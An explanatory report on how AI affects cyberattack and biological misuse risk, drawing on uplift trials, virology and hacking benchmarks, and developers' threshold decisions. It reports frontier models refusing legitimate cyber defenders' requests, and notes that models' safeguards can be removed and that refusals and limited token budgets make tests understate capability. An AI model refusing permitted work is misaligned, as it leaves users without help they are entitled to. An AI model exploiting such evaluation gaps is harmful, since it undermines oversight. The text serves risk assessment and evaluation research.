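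It is less clear how an increase in ordinary attacks would affect catastrophic risk. A catastrophe would require attacks that do far more damage or that reinforce one another, because a thousand separate thefts of customer data don't add up to the failure of a power grid. The targets could matter more than the methods. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne's judgement that, by 2028, attackers are "highly likely" to use AI against known flaws in the old technology that critical infrastructure still relies on, which would not be a new class of attack either.

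A failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*. Britain and EU states blamed Russia's security service. The newspaper does not attribute the attack to AI. The attack's potential damage was much greater than that of a typical data theft, but still well below Chin's threshold.

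### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI has already found many flaws that defenders can repair. New Zealand's NCSC says in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. In Britain, the NCSC's Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to examine government code, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the project's pilot uncovered hundreds of potential issues. Someone has to check each of these issues and repair the real ones.

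Developers can also give defenders a head start. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of them had found that ordinary frontier models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Safeguards can block defenders because a request to help protect a network can look much like a request to help attack it. OpenAI says the new model found previously unknown flaws in the engine that powers Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed them.

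Finding a flaw helps defenders only once they have fixed it. In late October, AI helped researchers discover two critical flaws in a programming language that supports 70% of the world's websites, and governments and companies had to work on urgent updates. The NCSC had warned in May of a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws accumulated over many years. The OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) summarises that warning.

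Suppose a company installs each security update 20 days after release, and attackers need 30 days to learn how to exploit the flaw that the update repairs. The company is protected. If AI reduces the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 18 days. Installing updates within a day would protect it in both cases. The NCSC now asks organisations to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems within hours rather than days.

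One reason to expect defenders to gain more than attackers is that they have better access. They can examine their own code before they release it, and a single repair to Chrome protects everyone who installs it. Developers can also restrict their best models to trusted users for a time. Kapoor and colleagues relied on this kind of advantage when they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low. The attacks reported since September partly support that judgment, because many attackers used cheap open-weight models while vetted defenders had access to better ones, though the attackers still got into some systems.

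An attacker needs to find only one system that defenders have failed to protect. Many organisations are slow to install security updates, and some old equipment cannot receive them. According to techUK, the NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often exploited flaws that an available update would have fixed. Using AI to find more flaws would not have helped these victims unless someone had also installed the updates sooner.

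The balance between attackers and defenders will probably differ between organisations. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. A browser used by billions of people could become safer in the same year that a small water company becomes easier to attack. An average across all organisations would not show this difference. If the weaker organisations run essential services, the risk of a catastrophe could rise even while most networks become more secure.

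A commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would shift to areas where people can still add something that AI cannot, such as rare skills, operations that affect physical equipment, and help from insiders. States have more of these resources than most criminals. If the argument is right, AI would make common cyberattacks available to many more people, but the most destructive ones would remain mainly the work of governments for some time.

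In the longer term, the NCSC wants technology that prevents whole classes of flaws, because it doesn't believe people can find and repair individual flaws as fast as AI discovers them. It is also building Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, over five years. If these projects work, they could make attacks less likely to succeed, however many people can attempt them. For now, the NCSC judges that the threat has grown faster than Britain's defences. It has a reason to sound urgent, since its job includes persuading organisations to spend money on security, but the slow repairs it describes were a problem before these models existed.

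## What has AI changed in the risk of biological misuse so far?

Deliberate biological attacks are too rare to study the way the NCSC studies break-ins, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers give models written tests of laboratory knowledge, compare people working with and without AI, and examine specialised models that design genetic material. By late 2026, general-purpose models outscored experts on the written tests and had given novices a large advantage on biology tasks done at a computer. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet.

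### Laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, the 322-question troubleshooting test from the 2025 forecasting study, was published in 2025 by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style tests miss many of the skills that laboratory work depends on, such as interpreting an ambiguous result by eye and deciding what to do next. This test is closer to showing a gardener a photograph of a wilting plant and asking what to change than to asking when to plant tomatoes. SecureBio chose questions about methods that both medical researchers and attackers could use, but left out openly hazardous material.

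Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick every true one and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with four statements would be right one time in 16. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took parts of the test to provide a human baseline. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

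In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also gave the test to novices, some of whom could use AI.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's o3 alone (2025) | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% |

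*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports the scores for the experts and o3, and also reports that o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test. Only one model SecureBio had tested before, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done the same.

The strict scoring can make a modest difference in knowledge look large. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right about 26% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time would do so about 53% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the experts, but that doesn't mean it has twice their knowledge of virology.

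Published scores also differ, for reasons that aren't always clear. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported 55% to 61% for the latest models, higher than SecureBio's own figure for GPT-5.5. Some results cover only the questions without images, so they aren't comparable with scores on the full test. Even with these differences, the leading models score well above the experts.

A high score on a written test shows that a model can diagnose a problem when an expert has described it well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. A written test also can't show whether someone could carry out the model's advice.

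### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that could be done at a computer. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, using AI for some and only the internet for others. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They did longer tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest, and each person worked either with AI or without it.

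AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 17% chance is odds of roughly 1 to 5). The 95% range for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a substantial improvement.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

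AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given all participants the most important scientific paper for the task, so nobody needed AI to find it. This suggests that some of AI's advantage on other tasks came from leading people to the right source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

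The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 alone scored 43.8%, compared with 27.7% for novices who could use o3 and several other models. Novices were also too confident in their answers. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, acting on a wrong answer can waste several days.

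### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do this kind of laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biology requests.

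Participants all attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The researchers chose their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

On the study's main measure, four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to suggest that AI hurt performance. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected far more of the AI group to complete the tasks.

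So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The results are more informative about large percentage-point gains. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range for the difference from 10 points in the internet group's favour to 7 points in the AI group's favour. Righetti's AI scenario assumes a ten-point gain for science graduates, and the mid-2025 models probably did not help these novices that much in eight weeks.

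The AI group appears to have made more partial progress. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

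Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success, had no effect or raised it considerably. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

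A much smaller study had a result slightly more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a common three-day laboratory task with bacteria. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five used only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A chemical test confirmed that three of the four with AI and two of the three without it had made the right product.

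These numbers are too small to show that AI helped. If four of the ten people would have finished on their first attempt with or without AI, a random split would still put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also advised anyone who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

The study is more useful for its observations of how people used AI. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

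### Why the results differ

AI helped much more in Zhang and colleagues' study than in the large laboratory trial, probably because the tasks were different. Better models can't explain the gap, because both studies used several of the same ones, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

The computer study gave participants questions that were already written. They could put each question to several models, compare the answers and choose one. The laboratory trial gave people only a broad goal, so they had to work out what to ask, decide whether the answer made sense and then do the work by hand. They also had to succeed at several tasks, and an early mistake could ruin days of work. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

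Some knowledge is lost at each of these stages. A novice may never describe a problem that the model could solve, or may receive good advice and still contaminate the sample. A model can therefore outscore every expert on a written test and greatly help novices with computer-based tasks, yet make little difference to how many of them complete laboratory tasks.

Earlier studies fit this explanation, although their small size limits what they can show. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them. A 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, and it was not statistically significant. A 2025 trial of Anthropic's models found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold. Zhang and colleagues report that such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to give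 the model stricter safeguards. But an Anthropic laboratory study the same year, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift.

### Viruses designed with AI

The studies above concern models that help people follow methods scientists already know. Good laboratory advice from these models could increase the number of people able to make a known virus. Biological design models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones. They affect a different part of the yearly risk, because they could help someone who is already skilled make something new and perhaps more harmful. The same tools can help researchers develop medicines and vaccines.

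In the most striking result so far, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two generative AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs became working phages that infected and killed *E. coli*. The two institutions say this was the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The team announced the result in August 2026, but the reference list in *PhageBench* (2026) dates the team's preprint to September 2025.

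The phages show that AI can help design a whole working virus, which is harder than designing one protein because the parts of a virus have to function together. But these viruses infect bacteria, so they don't directly threaten people. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests. This is limited reassurance, since responsible scientists would have good reason not to try, and anyone who succeeded in secret would be unlikely to publish.

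Success with phages may also be a poor guide to success with human viruses. Researchers can test many phage designs in dishes of bacteria and keep the ones that work. They have no comparable way to test how well a new virus would spread between people, so someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would have much less feedback on their designs.

That difficulty could shrink in other parts of the process. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems that design a protein, build it, test it and use the result to improve the next design, with growing automation at each stage. According to Hindustan Times, a relatively small biological design model can do this kind of work. If so, a shortage of computing power may limit access to design models less than access to frontier chatbots. But someone still has to use a laboratory to make what a model designs.

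### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Someone can read precise instructions for riding a bicycle and still fall off. If making a dangerous virus depends on tacit knowledge, even perfect written advice may not be enough for a novice.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that a person who has the right genetic material cannot necessarily produce a virus from it. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what happens in a laboratory "a significant constraint". The low completion rates in the large trial support this view.

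Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They claim that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only the basic skills. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so these skills are not rare.

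The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the 76 people with only the internet learned to keep cells growing, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This result fits the claim that novices can pick up basic skills quickly. But only 5 of the 76 completed all three core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and the organisers had simplified some of the work. Learning individual skills was evidently much easier than completing a project. A determined person with more than eight weeks might have done better.

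If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skill was never much of a barrier, the risk before AI was higher than many people thought, but that would not show that AI has increased it. To increase the risk, AI would have to supply something novices still lack, such as an expert's judgement about why an experiment failed, or reduce the skill they need.

#### Could AI provide the missing judgement?

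In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), part of a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, used the trial's records to investigate why people with AI had failed. They examined one task that involved both planning at a computer and work by hand. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group seemed to have got the planning right, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most people had failed because of poor laboratory skills.

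The participants' notebooks, however, show that only 29 people were using an approach that could have worked by their last attempt. Of these, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice on planning, where a chatbot should be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to poorly written questions.

Better advice might therefore have made a large difference. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable approach may also have been more careful in the lab. Bad planning advice was also not the only obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

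This analysis weakens the trial as evidence that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting society. The trial measured how much help people got from models that were often wrong, and those mistakes are easier to fix than a novice's lack of practice. But the analysis doesn't show that newer models would help people finish the laboratory work, because nobody repeated that work with them.

#### Could machines replace the skill?

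Automation could reduce how much practice a person needs. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write instructions for a robot that handles liquids in a laboratory. Every model did better than the median expert. In three laboratory checks, a robot following instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the intended DNA. But a human assistant told the model where the materials were and gave it photographs of the robot's workspace, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*.

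Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have developed AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, observes that such a system reduces the skill its users need but still depends on other people's skill. Humans built the laboratory, prepared and replaced its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and the researchers did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work.

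For now, automation seems to shift the barrier from laboratory skill to access to automated equipment. A person who can't do the work by hand would need to use an expensive automated laboratory, whose operators could check who was using it and why. That protection would weaken if the equipment became cheap enough to own privately, or if operators accepted orders without checking them.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

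The most useful next step would be to repeat the large laboratory trial with current models. If bad advice was the main reason people failed, many more novices should complete the core tasks this time. Novices should plan the work correctly but still fail to carry it out if the main obstacle was hands-on skill. The researchers would need to record where each attempt went wrong, because either bad advice or poor technique could cause a low completion rate.

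A third group could receive written advice from a human expert instead of an AI model. If those novices also failed, improving the AI's written advice would be unlikely to solve the problem. If they succeeded while the AI group failed, the barrier would be the quality of the models' advice, and future models might overcome it. Another group could use an automated laboratory, to show how much skill the machines replace. All of these experiments could use harmless materials, as the existing studies did.

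The trial would also have to be larger. If 6.6% of the internet-only group again finished and AI doubled that rate, the researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial. They would need fewer if they measured progress step by step or gave people more time so that more of them finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that laboratory studies take too long to repeat with every new model. They suggest using a few large studies to identify where AI helps people, then building faster tests around those points.

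None of the three main human studies tested trained biologists. Biologists need less help than novices, can write better questions and are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Righetti also thinks they are more likely to attempt an attack. There are far fewer of them than novices, but AI might give them more useful help, which a trial limited to novices would not measure.

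## Can tests of what models can do give early warning?

Nobody can run a large laboratory trial before every release, so developers rely mainly on quicker tests of the model itself. These tests can give early warning only if their results change well before any harm occurs and someone has decided in advance which results should trigger action.

### From a feared harm to an alarm

The usual method has six steps:

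1. Name the harm. For example, a criminal with little skill uses AI to take over a company's network.
2. Choose a safe stand-in task, such as an attack on a simulated network.
3. Set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are due.
4. Place an alarm below the threshold, at a result that an improving model should reach first.
5. Test models at regular intervals, and before each release.
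6. Act when a model sets off the alarm, by adding safeguards or by running slower, more realistic tests.

Developers design tests only for harms they have thought of, so they can miss a danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's policy no marks for finding unknown risks because the policy did not commit the company to any open-ended search for them before release.

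The safety margin between the alarm and the threshold has to cover the improvement that happens between tests and while the developer prepares its response. Suppose a developer tests every four months and needs another four to get safeguards ready. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking in February 2026, it will slightly more than triple in those eight months. For a threshold at ten-hour tasks, the alarm would have to go off at about three hours.

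A margin between the alarm level and the dangerous level helps only if models pass through it gradually. OpenAI's models jumped from never succeeding to always succeeding on AISI's Zero Energy range, so an alarm set at, say, a 20% success rate would have given no warning.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early attempt to build such an alarm. It proposed a test as one possible "tripwire" for caution and further testing. This was the trial with 50 experts and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Everyone completed five research tasks, which together covered the stages of a biological attack from idea to release, but nobody did any laboratory work. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

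GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as the level of concern, and on almost every task more people reached it with GPT-4 than without it. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and with 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't show that AI helps experts more than students.

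OpenAI also did not know how large a gain should count as worrying. It called for research on that question and warned against relying on statistical significance alone. Without an agreed threshold, a gain of 0.88 points could support either adding safeguards or doing nothing.

### Deciding that a model has crossed the line

One way to set an alarm level is to compare the model with human experts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the alarm level was 54%, the 80th percentile of scores from 12 experts with PhDs who answered 52 questions about fixing laboratory procedures. That is roughly the third-best expert's score, so a different group of 12 could easily have produced a different level. A model that passes this level can troubleshoot as well as a good scientist, but the comparison doesn't show how much the model would help someone who isn't a scientist.

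Another way is to measure uplift directly, with a decision rule fixed in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, sets out such a rule and applies it to an unreleased model. In the study, 527 people with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start. Others first made a plan using only public tools, then used the model to improve it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been made with AI.

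Under the rule, a gain counts as "material uplift" if it is at least 10% of the grading scale and statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain must also appear both among people who started from scratch with the model and among those who revised a plan with it.

Because the experts graded many aspects of each plan, the researchers also had to guard against chance results. If a model made no difference, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. The study uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, each result would have to meet a 0.25% level instead of 5%.

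Only the radiological plans met the rule. The researchers report that the company then trained the model against the problem and updated its content filters, and that the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test. In biology, the study found no material uplift, although experts rated 19% of the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's, above the framework's separate 10% threshold for expert-level instruction. A developer would have acted on the biology result if it used that threshold alone, but not if it required uplift.

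A strict rule like this avoids false alarms but may miss real gains. For instance, the model improved some operational parts of the chemical plans when people used it for revision, but this didn't count because the gain had to appear in both comparisons.

Whether a test gives a warning also depends on whether the developer has to prove danger or prove safety. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not show that AI helped, but its 95% range included gains of up to 7 percentage points. A developer that acts only on a proven gain would have done nothing, but one that had to rule out a gain of 5 points would have treated the same result as a warning.

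In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum cybersecurity alarm that all companies could share. A model would set it off by completing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, within 100 million tokens. They prefer this to a success rate such as 5% because people could argue endlessly about the right rate.

The alarm also requires the lower end of the statistical range for the model's success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the chosen method, a single success in ten attempts already meets that condition, so it adds no protection. A run of failures is the greater danger, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and the alarm would not go off.

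Anterola and colleagues list models with no successes in ten attempts as having a success rate below 5%. But at the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%. Ruling out a rate of 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

### Yellow lines and red lines

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) calls the early alarm a yellow line and the dangerous level above it a red line. A model would need only basic testing until it crossed the yellow line, and much stricter checks after that.

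In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applied this idea to 18 models. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should stop developing or deploying it until the risk has fallen.

One of the laboratory's yellow lines for cyber risk used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions. A model would cross the line by solving more than 40% of them, and the best model at the time solved 25%. The laboratory concluded in its summary that no model had crossed the cyber yellow lines, but in the cyber chapter it said it could not rule out that one had. The two statements are compatible if the laboratory doubted that the puzzles measured the danger well, but the summary is more reassuring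 than the chapter.

The results were less reassuring in biology, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, compared with 38.4% for human experts. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said a firmer conclusion would require a detailed study of how an attacker might use them.

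The laboratory set no score for the cyber red line, because it thought existing tests were too unrealistic and wanted security experts to make the final judgement. That is reasonable, but it leaves the safety margin unknown. A model that solved 41% of the puzzles would set off the alarm, but nobody could say how much more capable it would have to become to be intolerably dangerous.

### Tests that run out of room

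A year after the Shanghai laboratory set its yellow line at 40%, Anterola and colleagues reported a top Cybench score of about 93%. Some of the increase may come from different test conditions, since the laboratory had allowed only one run per puzzle and at most 30 messages. Even so, the best models were far above the yellow line. Cybench was saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them.

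Tests of longer tasks have the same problem. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours. METR says in its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one model could complete 20-hour tasks and its successor 100-hour tasks, these tests might show little difference between them.

Whether a test looks saturated can also depend on which part of it people use. CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws, has 1,507 tasks. Anterola and colleagues report that the best success rate on the full set was about 20%, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI used internally. If a company publishes only the higher figure, outsiders have little idea how close models are to saturating the full test.

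Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but this can take months, as it did with Zero Energy, and the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Shanghai report, expanded the report's test of realistic cyberattacks from 15 environments to 32. The earlier edition set a yellow line at half the available points. Scoring half the points on a harder test takes more ability, so the old line can't simply carry over. Testers would have to run older models on the new test or choose a new line.

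Anterola and colleagues say a good indicator must still have room for higher scores, have been validated by other groups, and bear directly on the risk. In cybersecurity, their best candidate in July 2026 was a range called The Last Ones, on which the leading models completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. By December, OpenAI's models were solving a harder range every time. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to justify any numerical alarm level.

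### Scores that understate a model

A test measures what a model did with the settings, tools and effort that the testers gave it. People who use the model later may get it to do more. When the Shanghai laboratory tested Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b on Cybench, the model solved 5% of the puzzles with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it switched on.

The token budget makes a similar difference. On The Last Ones, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that never completes the attack with 100 million tokens might do so with more. A fixed budget allows fair comparisons between models, but an attacker can use as many tokens as seem worthwhile.

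Refusals can also hide ability. On one biology test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the released models scored about 0% because they always refused to answer. That score reflects their safeguards rather than their knowledge, which is especially important for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI dealt with refusals in its 2024 trial by giving experts the special version of GPT-4. However, it didn't let the model browse the web or use data-analysis tools, which it acknowledged could have made GPT-4 more useful.

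These problems all make warnings come too late. Some tests instead overstate the danger, since a model that takes over an undefended simulated network might fail against a real security team. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of error cancel out, so a developer can't treat a raw score as an unbiased estimate.

### Results that arrive after newer models

Trials with people are more realistic than puzzles, but they are slow. In 2024, RAND published a trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. It found no significant difference between teams with and without AI, but it had tested models from the summer of 2023. By the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in 2026, developers had released better models than those it tested.

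A developer can avoid this delay by running a trial before release, as in the Amazon study, where the results led to changes in the model before its wider deployment. But the researchers had to invite more than 7,000 people to find 527 suitable participants, and experts graded every plan four to six times. Few organisations could do this for each new model.

The results of quick tests go out of date too. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that models available by the end of January 2026 consistently failed hacking puzzles that required long planning. By April, AISI had seen Claude Mythos Preview complete the 32-step attack. A statement about what models can't do needs a date, and this one was useful for about three months at most.

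### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

Developers have had to make decisions despite these weaknesses. The table lists some of the main ones, as the companies announced them.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Does not need the stronger protections |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Gets them as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" in biology as a precaution |
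| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as "High" in cyber as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Below the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cyber not ruled out |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cyber |

Anthropic's stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, aim mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need them but that the company expected later models might. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the protections if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not shown that it was sufficiently far below that threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not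 yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold.

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High level for biological risk. A month later, OpenAI applied that level to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The forecast was correct, although OpenAI made both the forecast and the decision that confirmed it.

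In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applied the High level as a precaution. Six months later, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. In September, after less than four weeks of uncertainty, the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level.

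Companies can also reach different decisions about similar models because they have different thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 policy contained no cyber threshold, so a model could complete AISI's simulated attack without crossing any formal threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is likely to cause, whereas OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High even if it fell below Google DeepMind's threshold.

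Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known types and CB-2 for new ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thus no longer described the help that a model below CB-2 could give as small.

### What a precautionary alarm can measure

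The reason to act on "cannot rule out" is that a warning should come before anyone is certain of the danger. OpenAI, explaining its approach to biology, said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Anthropic said that acting early gave it time to develop and improve its protections before it needed them. It expected the filters to block some legitimate requests and moderately increase its computing costs. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm the filters are meant to prevent, so it makes sense to accept some false alarms.

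The objection is that such a decision may reflect the limits of the tests more than the model's abilities. A developer might be unable to rule out a danger because its model is very capable or because its tests are poor, and its announcement would be the same either way. In a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The difference may not matter to someone using the model, because the safeguards are the same, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to measure risk.

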